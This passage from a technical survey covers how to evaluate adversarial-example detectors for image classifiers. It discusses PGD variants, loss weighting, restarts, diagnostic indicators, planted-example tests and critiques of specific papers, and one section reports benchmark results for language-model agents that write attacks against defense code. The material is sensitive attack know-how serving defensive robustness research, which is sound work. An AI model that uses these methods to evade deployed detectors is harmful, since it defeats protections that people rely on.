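The opening step of $2\varepsilon$ may also be too large. It sends every pixel with a nonzero gradient to an edge of its range, and a detector may reject nearly all such images. The run would then stay far from any image that passes for at least its first 22%. A separate run starting at $\varepsilon/4$ or $\varepsilon/2$ is worth trying. Momentum can interfere with orthogonal PGD, because the movement it carries over isn't orthogonal to the current gradient. An evaluator can turn momentum off for that attack or project the combined movement instead.

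If the defense makes random choices, two evaluations of the same image can give different scores. When this noise is larger than the real progress, about half the steps appear to be improvements, and APGD shrinks the step size unnecessarily. Averaging the score over the same fixed set of random draws before and after a step reduces this problem.

### Checking every iterate

Testing the image from every step, as recommended earlier, may require extra code. Doldo found that the standard PGD implementations in the widely used libraries Foolbox, CleverHans and ART don't check for success during the run. For a deterministic defense, the check adds almost no computation because the attack already computes the classifier's and detector's outputs at every step. If the attack uses gradients from a smoothed copy of the defense, each check needs an extra forward pass through the real defense.

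With a weighted-sum loss, APGD's record of the best image can miss a successful attack. The image with the best total may fool only one of the classifier and the detector, even if an earlier image fooled both. Code that stops attacking an image as soon as the classifier is wrong must also change, because the detector may still reject that image.

If the defense is randomized, checking many iterates can also pick up errors that it makes by chance, so the evaluator should retest each apparent success with fresh random draws.

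### Draws, targets and restarts

The number of random draws that an attack needs depends on the defense. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) built attacks on a randomized stand-in model and tried them on other systems. Using five draws per step instead of one helped substantially, but using ten added little more and took much longer. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomized defense, found gains beyond ten draws. At a budget of 8/255, going from 5 draws to 20 lowered the defense's robust accuracy by about 19 points, with 6.34 of those points coming from the increase from 10 to 20. At 1/255, that last increase lowered it by only 1.06 points. Neither system is a detector of the kind discussed here, but both results support doubling the number of draws until the success rate stops rising.

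Trying more target classes is usually a better use of compute than restarting an untargeted attack more times. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts of APGD with one run for each of nine target classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points, although it also used nearly twice as many steps. On MNIST, the untargeted restarts usually did slightly better. For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein targeted the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. With a detector, those classes may not be the easiest targets, because the detector may flag inputs more readily for some classes than for others.

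The original evaluation of one CIFAR-10 defense used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which reduced accuracy to 52.81%. Croce and Hein's targeted APGD reduced it to 52.85% with 900 steps, one fortieth as many.

Restarts strengthen an attack only if the evaluator counts a success from any of them. The adaptive attack in *A Few Large Shifts* takes 50 steps of size 0.002 from a random start and is run five times. These runs act as restarts if a success in any of them counts. If the reported figure is an average over the runs, they only show how much the result varies, and the attack is no stronger than a single run.

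### A longer attack that detectors caught more easily

A recent test shows that a longer attack can look weaker. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) proposes a way to reuse a detector after its owner replaces the classifier. The detector reads the classifier's internal layers. It was tested with four attacks, each of which adds a classifier loss to a detector loss, both with a weight of 1. A lower AUC means the attack evades the detector better.

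| Attack | Steps | Detector AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD-20 | 20 | 0.874 |
| Margin-loss PGD | 40 | 0.885 |
| APGD-style | 100 | 0.912 |

The 100-step attack was also the easiest to detect for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier, which is the opposite of what an attacker wants. The detector's AUC was 0.877 on this attack and 0.810 on PGD-20.

The fixed weights may be the reason. The cross-entropy gradient is largest once the classifier is confidently wrong, while the detector term's gradient shrinks as the detector comes to accept the image. A longer attack can therefore lead to more perturbation waste. Vashagh and Razavi-Far fixed both weights in every experiment, so we can't tell from their results whether a larger detector weight would have reversed the order.

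The APGD-style attack differs from PGD-20 in its momentum, its schedule and how it chooses the final image, as well as in its number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of running the attack longer. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also note that it isn't the standard APGD code. The AUC includes images that failed to fool the classifier, and they report accuracy under attack only as an average over all four attacks (about 9%). FGSM's low AUC may therefore partly come from images that passed the detector but kept the correct label. The share of images that beat both the classifier and the detector, counted for each attack and then for all four together, would show which attack was strongest. Without it, the AUC of 0.912 is weak evidence that the detector resists long attacks.

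### What a thorough search costs

The settings multiply. An attack with 100 steps, 9 target classes, 5 restarts and 40 random draws per step needs

$$100 \times 9 \times 5 \times 40 = 180{,}000$$

gradient evaluations per image. For 1,000 images that is 180 million, or 50 hours on hardware that manages 1,000 per second. Trying eight values of $\lambda$ would take more than two weeks.

Most images don't need the full search. Suppose that one run at a single target, with 40 draws per step, takes 4 million evaluations and breaks 700 of the 1,000 images. Running the other eight targets on the remaining 300 takes 9.6 million. If 100 images survive, the four extra restarts at all nine targets take 14.4 million. The total is 28 million, less than a sixth of what the full search would take on every image, and an image still counts as robust only if it survives the whole search. This shortcut needs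 a fixed detection threshold. An evaluator who wants the whole ROC curve has to keep lowering the detector's score after the first success.

Ending a run early when it can no longer succeed saves more computation. Doldo's check for repeated images often cut the number of iterations by a factor of 10 on ImageNet models. With momentum, the next step also depends on the previous image, so both images have to recur before the evaluator can stop. Doldo also found that most images that PGD breaks need relatively few steps, but some need thousands. The average loss can be flat even when more steps would break some of these images, so it is worth running a small sample of the unbroken images for several thousand steps before setting a limit for the rest.

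## Checking whether the attack is strong enough

If a long, well-designed attack still fails on many images, the success rate alone doesn't show why. The defense may be robust on those images, or the attack may have missed adversarial examples. Some results, such as a success rate that falls as the budget grows, clearly point to a faulty attack.

### Symptoms, causes and next experiments

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next experiment |
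|---|---|---|
| Success stays below 100% with an unlimited budget | The loss favors failed images, or the optimizer gets stuck | Compare the loss on a failed image with the loss on a clean image of the target class |
| Success falls as ε grows | Badly scaled steps, or perturbation waste | Restart the larger-budget attack from images that succeeded at the smaller budget |
| A single-step attack beats an iterative one | Misleading gradients, or a loss that keeps rewarding confidence | Repeat the comparison on the classifier alone |
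| Random noise or a gradient-free attack beats gradients | Masked gradients, or errors that the defense makes by chance | Submit the clean image as many times as the noise attack queried the defense |
| The loss improves but success doesn't | An inconsistent loss, or perturbation waste | Log the target's margin and the detector's score separately |
| Success is still rising at the last step | Too few steps | Double the number of steps |

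An attack with an unlimited perturbation budget should always succeed, because the attacker could submit a clean image $x_t$ of the target class that the detector accepts. The original attack on the temporal-dependency detector failed this check. The check is fair only if the attack takes enough steps, since 20 steps of 2/255 can't move a pixel by more than 40/255, even if ε allows any change.

The clean image $x_t$ also helps to show whether an attack failed because of its loss or its optimizer. Suppose the detector rejects scores above 0, and a weighted-sum attack ends on an image with a classifier loss of 0.01 and a detector score of 3. The clean image has a classifier loss of 0.5 and a detector score of −1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is 0.31 for the failed image and 0.40 for the clean one. Minimizing this loss favors the failed image, so a better optimizer won't help. With $\lambda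 = 1$, the totals are 3.01 and −0.5. If the attack still ends on the failed image, the problem is the optimizer, and the evaluator should check the gradients, the step size and the number of steps.

Perturbation waste can make an attack's success rate fall as ε grows. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the attack succeeds only when $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 0.8. Optimizing a weighted sum with $\lambda$ below 1 pushes $\delta$ to the edge of the budget, so the attack succeeds with a budget of 0.7 and fails with a budget of 1. It's best to compare budgets image by image, because two attacks can have the same success rate but break different images. An image that the attack breaks at one budget also counts as broken at every larger budget.

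When FGSM outperforms PGD on a classifier alone, the cause is usually gradient masking, because one large step can jump over a region where small steps go the wrong way. With a detector, PGD may also do worse because its many steps can produce the extreme confidence that the detector catches. If PGD outperforms FGSM on the classifier alone and does worse only when the detector is present, the attack's loss function is a more likely cause than gradient masking.

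A gradient-free attack has less information than PGD, so it should normally find fewer adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues found that such attacks can sometimes optimize a loss that is hard to differentiate, so an evaluator should keep any adversarial examples they find. If a gradient-free attack finds more than PGD does, the evaluator should also look for a fault in the gradients.

If the loss improves but the attack's success rate doesn't, the separate logs of the margin and the detector's score usually show why. If the margin keeps growing after the label has changed, while the detector's score stays above its threshold, the problem is perturbation waste. If neither the margin nor the relevant score improves, the loss must be improving through something else, such as the score of a detector that the system won't use.

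### Testing the components separately

The evaluator should attack the classifier alone, then the detector alone, then both, using the same budget each time. An undefended classifier has almost no resistance at 8/255. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0% and an adversarially trained network's to 48%. If an undefended classifier keeps much of its accuracy, the problem is in the gradients or the attack code, and the evaluator can fix it before working on the detector. The joint success rate cannot exceed the classifier's true error rate under attack, because a joint success requires a wrong label.

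The detector test should start from an image that the detector rejects, such as the result of baseline PGD, because the detector normally accepts clean images already. The attack then lowers the detector's score without regard to the label. A second useful test raises the score of a clean image until the detector rejects it. If neither test changes the score, the detector's gradient needs to be fixed.

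If both component attacks succeed and the joint attack fails, either the loss combines the two objectives badly or no image within the budget meets both conditions. Raising the threshold $\phi$ until the detector accepts everything helps to distinguish these cases. The joint attack should then succeed as often as the attack on the classifier alone. If it doesn't, the detector's term in the loss is interfering with the attack on the classifier.

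For a randomized defense, the evaluator should also fix the random seed, which makes the defense deterministic, and check that clean accuracy stays about the same. If the attack now succeeds on images where it used to fail, randomness caused those failures, but if it still fails, randomness isn't the main obstacle. Repeating the test with several seeds reduces the risk that an unusual seed skews the result.

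To break the real defense, the final images must succeed on fresh random draws, not just with a fixed seed, and more often than a clean image fails by chance. Fooling the system on 90% of draws is a strong result if the clean image fails on only 10%, but it is meaningless if the clean image also fails on 90%.

### Six automatic warning signs

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into indicators that software can compute from an attack's run.

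| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply around the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The last image fails but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving near the end | More steps or larger steps |
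| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the defense but not the real one | Attack the whole defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. For unstable predictions, the software samples $s = 100$ points within a distance of 0.001 of the image and compares their losses $L_i$ with the loss $L_0$ at the image itself:

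$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

A value of 10% or more triggers the indicator. The average value was 41% for the k-winners-take-all defense and 100% for a defense that randomly transforms images. It was below 4% for every defense without noisy gradients.

For incomplete optimization, let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss found up to step $i$ of an $n$-step attack. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last $k = 10$ steps:

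$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

If $D$ is 1% or more, the attack needs more steps. For example, if the best loss fell from 5 to 1 over the whole run, and from 1.1 to 1 in the last ten steps, then $D$ is 0.1/4, or 2.5%. In a 10-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so $D$ is 100% whenever the loss improves at all. This happened with the original attack on Ensemble Diversity.

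Before running the attack, the evaluator checks the gradients and the stability of the loss on about ten images, because a fault in either would waste the full run. The evaluator checks the next three indicators in the table after the attack has finished. If none of them shows a fault and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on a small sample.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defenses with flawed evaluations, using 100 images for each. Every evaluation triggered at least one indicator. After the suggested repairs, robust accuracy fell from between 32% and 95% to 9% or less. PGD triggered none of the indicators on the undefended network or the adversarially trained one. However, Pintor and colleagues had checked their thresholds on the same models, and most of the flaws were already known, so these results don't show how many flaws the indicators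 would miss in a new evaluation.

The indicators do apply to detectors, though the evidence is limited to a few cases. One of the seven defenses was Deep Neural Rejection, by Sotgiu and colleagues, which reads a network's internal layers and adds a rejection class to its output. The original attack, PGD without the sign operation, had not converged and sometimes got stuck in the rejection class. Even with no limit on the perturbation, this attack failed on all ten images tested. Running it for longer and changing its loss to avoid the rejection class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. Another of the seven defenses was one component of "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", and a repaired attack reduced its robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

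The transfer-failure indicator is especially relevant to detectors. Baseline PGD in effect attacks a copy of the defense without the detector, so an image that fools the classifier but not the detector triggers the indicator. An attack that includes the detector in an unsuitable loss may not trigger the indicator, because it may not fool the classifier either. For every indicator, the evaluator also has to count an attack as successful only if the image gets a wrong label and passes the detector.

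A warning doesn't prove that a defense is weak. The unconstrained attack also failed on some images for six other published defenses, and for one of them, the confidence-calibrated training of Stutz, Hein and Schiele, it failed on all ten images tested. Pintor and colleagues called these evaluations unreliable but did not report a stronger attack on any of the six defenses. They also say that an evaluation without warnings may still miss a better attack.

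### Planting an adversarial example

A more direct test is to give the attack a problem known to have a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify the defended network so that every tested image has an adversarial example within the budget, then run the original attack on the modified network. If the attack can't find an example there, its failure on the real defense is poor evidence of robustness.

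For each clean image, the test works as follows:

1. Sample many points well inside the budget and at least one point on its edge. For most defenses, Zimmermann and colleagues used 999 inner points and one edge point.
2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes. It must put the clean image and the inner points in one class and the edge point in the other.
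4. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the edge point is an adversarial example. If it can't, skip the image.
5. Attack the modified network and record whether the attack finds any image in the wrong class.

The rest of the network stays the same, so any gradient masking in the earlier layers remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the new layer's weights so that its logits stay in the original range, since very large or small logits can make a weak attack fail. They tested 512 CIFAR-10 images per defense and required an attack success rate of at least 95%.

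The test is informative only if random guessing usually fails it, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points within the budget. They make the test harder by using more inner points, or by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted example, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. They recommend starting with the hardest setting and making the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if random guessing does much worse at that setting.

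The test covers detectors and has two versions, both of which an attack must pass. In the regular version, the planted image must also pass the detector, and the attack has to find a misclassified image that the detector accepts. The detector doesn't change. Because the test also has to suit feature matching, it gives the attack extra images to use as guides. These images are outside the budget, but the detector accepts them and the new last layer misclassifies them.

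An attack that ignores the detector could still pass the regular version, because the detector was built for the original classification problem and may hardly ever reject images in the new one. The inverted version deals with this by planting an image that the detector rejects and reversing the detector's decision. The attack then has to find an image with the wrong label that the original detector would flag. An attack that passes only one version probably isn't taking the detector into account.

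Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven failed. Three of the defenses were detectors: "The Odds are Odd", the honeypot defense and ML-LOO. No independent team had yet re-evaluated ML-LOO, which analyzes a classifier's earlier layers. The attack in its original evaluation did not target the detector, and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with PGD that combined a classifier loss with feature matching. The new attack scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

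The test also exposed a bug in the original attack on a defense by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Its code had left the network's batch normalization layers in training mode, which changed the network's behavior during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the rate to 100% and reduced the real defense's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

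Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. One attacked the network's predicted class instead of the true class, so the attack could correct mistakes on images that the network already misclassified. The test can't reveal this flaw because the modified network always labels the clean image correctly. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded over 75% of the time. A loss that targets the wrong class's detector could also be hard to catch, because with only two classes there is only one wrong class.

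Failing the test doesn't invalidate a successful attack, though an even better attack may exist. Four of the stronger attacks that had broken the real defenses still scored below 95%, including the one that Bryniarski and colleagues used on the honeypot defense. The test also needs changes if the defense doesn't end in a linear layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues warn that these changes may be difficult or impossible for some generative classifiers.

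### How much can software automate?

These aids can show that an attack is weak, but someone still has to design a better one. Researchers disagree about how much of that work software can do.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is the best-known attempt at a standard attack suite. It runs four attacks in a standard configuration and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a margin loss divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square, which uses random search without gradients.

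Tramèr and colleagues argue that people must design adaptive attacks by hand for each defense. Four of the thirteen defenses they broke had also been tested with AutoAttack, which only partly succeeded on two that their own attacks broke completely. AutoAttack also can't handle detectors directly. Tramèr and colleagues also propose an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem" that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it.

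Bryniarski and colleagues agree that automated attacks are generally difficult to apply to detectors, but they hope their update rule will help. Selective and orthogonal PGD give an automated attack suite a standard way to handle two conditions without tuning $\lambda$. Both attacks still need a usable gradient from the detector, and for the SPAM features Bryniarski and colleagues had to build one by hand. Their method could therefore automate much of the search, but it would not repair an unfamiliar detector's gradients.

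Pintor and colleagues' results also show why a fixed suite of attacks can give misleading results. On Deep Neural Rejection, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. On the component of "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", the figures were 3% and 68%, respectively. Running APGD with both losses solves the problem in these two cases because one of them works, but a detector could defeat both. AutoAttack now automatically warns about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench, a public ranking of defenses, flags an evaluation when Square finds more adversarial examples than the gradient-based attacks.

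Pintor and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool by Yao and colleagues (2021) that automatically chooses an attack for each defense by trying different attacks, settings and loss functions. It outperforms AutoAttack but needs much more computation. Its search depends on the options its developers provide, so it could fail to break a defense that requires a new kind of loss.

Language-model agents could remove that restriction, since they can read a defense's code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests them on 75 implementations of image defenses, 51 from real research code and 24 from a teaching course that presents known defenses in a simple form. An agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the budget. It breaks the defense if robust accuracy falls below half of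 clean accuracy.

The benchmark includes several detectors, among them the honeypot defense, "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" and the sentiment-analysis detector. The overall scores combine results on detectors with results on other defenses, so they don't show how well agents attack detectors in particular.

In the version from March 2025, the best single model on the real code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 11 of the 51 defenses. The agent worked in four stages, and the number of defenses that it got through fell at each one:

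| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense correctly on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Build a working single-step attack | 13 |
| Build a working iterative attack | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 38 came before the agent had a working single-step attack, so most of the difficulty was in running the code and getting useful gradients. Old software was a particular obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Designing a loss for a detector would add another difficulty, and none of the four stages is devoted to it.

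The newest scores found come from the July 2025 conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025). Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the teaching versions, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. Language models have improved considerably since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The gap between the two sets is still a good reason not to judge an attack tool only on clean, simplified code.

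These results also weaken the strongest form of Tramèr and colleagues' argument. Their informal theorem applies to a fixed attack, whereas an agent can design a new one after reading the defense. For any given agent, there may still be a defense it can't break, but the same is true of any team of researchers. The 2025 scores still support their advice to design attacks by hand, but don't show that automated attacks must be weaker than attacks designed by hand.

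### What a failed attack leaves open

Passing every check in this section doesn't prove that a defense is robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof, since a flaw in a proof doesn't make the theorem false but does remove the reason to believe it. Similarly, a failed planted-example test leaves the defense's robustness unknown, and a passed test removes only one reason for doubt.

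A successful attack is much easier to verify. Anyone with the original defense and the altered images can check each image against the budget, the classifier and the detector's threshold, regardless of how the attacker found it. If a paper claims 55% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, verified attacks on 451 of them refute it. A single verified attack refutes a claim that no adversarial example exists within the budget.

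The check has to use the real defense, because an attack may succeed only against a faulty copy or one with poor settings. Carlini, Rando and colleagues say that success on their benchmark should not count as a conclusive break, since they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings. A defense's developers are well placed to notice such errors. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defenses before publishing and offered them the code or the adversarial examples. Twelve teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

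## Judging a detector's claim to withstand adaptive attacks

Most readers of a detector paper will never attack the detector themselves. They can still judge its claim by looking at how its developers attacked it. Eight questions cover most of the faults described so far:

- What did the attacker know, and how large was the perturbation budget?
- Which loss did the attack optimize, and did it include the score that the detector actually uses?
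- How did the evaluators choose λ, or avoid needing it?
- How many steps and restarts did the attack take, and did a success in any restart count?
- Did the attack try one wrong class, each wrong class in turn, or any wrong class?
- What was the false positive rate, and which clean images set the threshold?
- How did the evaluators count attacked images that never fooled the classifier?
- Which checks did they run on the attack itself?

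A missing answer leaves part of the claim untested, but it isn't evidence that the detector is weak.

### A detector that compares a network's layers

The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* combines two scores. For the first, small auxiliary networks reconstruct a classifier's earlier layers from its last hidden layer, and the score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. For the second, the detector slightly transforms the image and compares the change in the classifier's output with the change in its internal features. It uses clean images to put both scores on a common scale, then squares and adds them. Squaring makes an unusually low score as suspicious as an unusually high one, so an attack has to produce ordinary scores.

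The main adaptive test is a white-box, untargeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier at a budget of 8/255. Over 50 steps, it minimizes a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the combined detector score, with BPDA for the rescaling step. Robust accuracy here is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack fails to produce a wrong label that the detector accepts:

| λ | 5% false positives | 25% false positives | 50% false positives |
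|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4% | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 51.2% | 73.0% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 44.5% | 68.5% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack beats the system on almost four fifths of the images. *A Few Large Shifts* reports this openly, although the same detector had caught over 99% of PGD attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The attack also targets the right score, since attacks on either component alone were weaker against the combined detector. At a false positive rate of 50%, those attacks left 72% to 73% robust accuracy, compared with 68.5% for this one.

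The treatment of λ is less satisfactory because the attack gets stronger with each increase in λ, and the largest value tried is the most effective at every threshold. The next step is to try 2, 4 and 8, and to keep increasing λ until the attack weakens. Until someone does this, the figures in the bottom row are loose upper limits.

The table averages five runs, so the runs don't act as restarts. With λ at 1 and a false positive rate of 5%, the standard deviation between runs is 8 points. On 1,000 images, different random starts would account for only about 1.3 points. Unless the test used very few images, something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps newly trained auxiliary networks. In that case, some versions of the detector are much weaker than the average, and a paper should report this. The paper lists restarts and stronger attacks on the detector as future work.

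Orthogonal PGD, which needs no λ, left robust accuracy at 33.7% with the same budget and a 5% false positive rate, so the weighted sum was the stronger attack. The paper's gradient measurements suggest that projection weakened orthogonal PGD. On images that ordinary PGD had already pushed across the class boundary, the median cosine between the classifier's gradient and the reconstruction score's gradient was −0.76. At that angle, projection keeps only about 42% of a step's progress. At a budget of 0.01, the paper reports results only for orthogonal PGD, which left robust accuracy at 75.4%. That figure is less trustworthy because it comes from the attack that was weaker at 8/255.

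The paper also includes a gradient-free attack, SimBA, as a check for gradient masking. With 1,000 queries per image, SimBA reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, but the system with the detector kept 97.6%. SimBA queried only the classifier's output, not the detector's score, so this result shows that the classifier can be fooled without gradients but doesn't show whether the detector masks gradients. A random search that minimized both the classifier and detector losses would have tested that.

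The false positive rate is measured carefully. The threshold was set on clean images that were not used in training, and the detector rejected 5.58% of other clean images, close to the intended 5%. But the false positive rate depends heavily on the kind of clean image. The same threshold rejected 35% of images with added noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Recalibrating on images of the same kind brought both rates back to about 5%.

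### A test on batches of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that judges a batch of images instead of a single one. It compares the batch with a reference set of clean images, using features from the classifier's last hidden layer. One statistic measures how much the two sets of features differ in spread. The other compares how the features respond when random noise is added to each image. USAD combines the two statistics, accounting for how they vary together on clean images.

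A permutation test sets the threshold by pooling the reference images and the batch, repeatedly splitting the pool at random, and computing the statistic for each split. If the statistic for the original split is higher than 95% of these values, the detector rejects the batch. This guarantees that the detector rejects at most 5% of clean batches, as long as they come from the same distribution as the reference set.

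The adaptive attack is a form of PGD that raises the classifier's loss and lowers the statistic that the detector uses. Zhou and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of adversarial batches that each test rejected:

| Statistic | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, adaptive | 50 images, ordinary PGD | 50 images, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature spread | 100% | 18.6% | 100% | 61.4% |
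| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Combined | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 100% |

Feature spread looked perfect under ordinary PGD but failed badly once the attack targeted it, so it was worth testing each statistic against its own attack. The combined test resisted attack much better than either statistic alone. Evading one statistic may make the other harder to evade, which would be a real strength. But the combined loss may also be harder to optimize, and then a better attack would do more damage. Logging both statistics during the attack would help distinguish these explanations. Another useful check, which would take little compute, is to run the combined test on the batches built against each single statistic.

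The rejection rates in the table don't show how many of the adaptive images still fooled the classifier. A reader needs both figures for the same batches, because Kaya and colleagues' attack on an earlier batch detector could lower the rejection rate only by fooling the classifier less often.

The false positive rate here is also measured per batch, so it can't be compared directly with a per-image rate. At a rate of 5%, a system that checks 10,000 clean images in batches of 50 runs 200 tests and raises up to ten false alarms on average. Each alarm applies to a whole batch and doesn't identify which images are adversarial.

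The threat model matters even more, because an attacker who needs only one success can hide an adversarial image among clean ones. When batches of 50 mixed clean images with ordinary PGD images, the combined test rejected 90% of batches that were 60% clean, but only 35% of those that were 80% clean. A single adversarial image among 49 clean ones would probably pass. An attacker could also mix clean images with adaptive ones, which should be even harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues present the method as a monitoring layer that complements detectors for single images, and their results support that more modest use.

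They also prove that the rejection rate approaches 100% as the batch and the reference set grow, if adversarial and clean images differ in feature spread or in their response to noise. The proof doesn't guarantee detection of an adaptive attack, because such an attack tries to remove those differences.

### Attacking every detector through its own score

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep the classifier fixed and train a copy of it as a "verifier". The system rejects an image when the verifier's probability for the classifier's predicted class falls below a threshold. Each class has its own threshold, set on separate clean images. The system rejects between 5.1% and 5.6% of clean test images.

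The paper's best feature is its comparison with four other detectors. It attacks each one's own score, including the scores of detectors that use only the classifier's confidence. An attack designed for the verifier would have revealed little about the other detectors. On CIFAR-10, all four accepted at least 98% of the images that fooled the classifier, while the verifier accepted 57%.

For several older detectors, *A Few Large Shifts* and Lapid and colleagues take a shortcut by reporting robust accuracies that equal 100% minus the targeted success rates published by Bryniarski and colleagues. For Dense Layer Analysis at a budget of 0.01, for example, a success rate of 37.4% becomes a robust accuracy of 62.6%. These numbers come from different classifiers, and a targeted success rate gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

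Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the verifier with four targeted attacks. Ordinary PGD and APGD each took 80 steps and included the verifier in the loss. A third attack started from images produced by AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, and refined them with 80 steps of PGD against both networks. All three had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The fourth was an $\ell_2$ attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner, with a budget of 3.0. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the classifier also passed the verifier:

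| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then refinement | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| $\ell_2$ attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

These percentages leave out attacks that failed to fool the classifier. That is acceptable because the paper also reports that the attacks reached their target class at least 96.4% of the time. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD therefore fooled the classifier and evaded the detector on 55% to 57% of images. Each image had only one target class, so an attack that tried all nine other classes would succeed more often.

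The three $\ell_\infty$ attacks give very similar results, which suggests that longer runs of the same kind would add little. This is weaker evidence that no better attack exists, because all three follow gradients through the same two networks. The paper doesn't give the weight on the verifier's loss, the step size or the number of restarts for these tests, so readers would have to look for them in the released code.

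The $\ell_2$ results look like a failure to generalize to a new norm, but the budgets also differ in size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every one of them by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74,$$

so the $\ell_2$ budget of 3.0 allows every change that the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, and many more. The same is true of SVHN, whose images are the same size. STL-10 images are normally 96 pixels on each side, which makes the corresponding length about 5.2. If the experiment used that size, the $\ell_2$ budget was comparatively small there, which would help to explain why the attack did so much worse on STL-10.

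On CIFAR-10, the system's robust accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks is at most 45% on images that the classifier originally got right. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had about the same accuracy at the same budget without a detector. The verifier lets the system use a classifier that is more accurate on clean images (93% instead of 87%), but the system also rejects more than 5% of clean images.

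### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

Nearly all of the verifier's resistance comes from training on adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that part of the training, the share of attacks it accepted rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The paper's other main idea is to make the training attacks imitate typical internal activations of the target class. The paper reports that this improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images but also raised the share of attacks it accepted from 51% to 57%.

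Lapid and colleagues apply the same principle to a detector that simply labels images as clean or adversarial. They first train it on ordinary PGD images, which it learns to recognize almost perfectly. They then fine-tune it for 20 epochs with a method they call RADAR, which repeats this loop:

1. Take a batch of clean images and run orthogonal PGD against the classifier and the current detector.
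2. Combine the clean and attacked images in equal numbers.
3. Update the detector's weights so that it tells the two groups apart, leaving the classifier unchanged.

The next batch then faces the updated detector, so the attack and the detector keep adapting to each other. Clean images that the detector rejects are still lost, so Lapid and colleagues aren't quite right to argue that keeping the classifier the same avoids any trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

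They tested six network architectures on CIFAR-10, SVHN and 50 ImageNet classes, with 100-step attacks at a budget of 16/255. Before fine-tuning, selective and orthogonal PGD both had an average SR@5 of about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 98% or more on the other datasets. Afterwards, SR@5 was at most 6% for every detector and zero for most. (These attacks were untargeted, although SR@N normally refers to targeted ones.)

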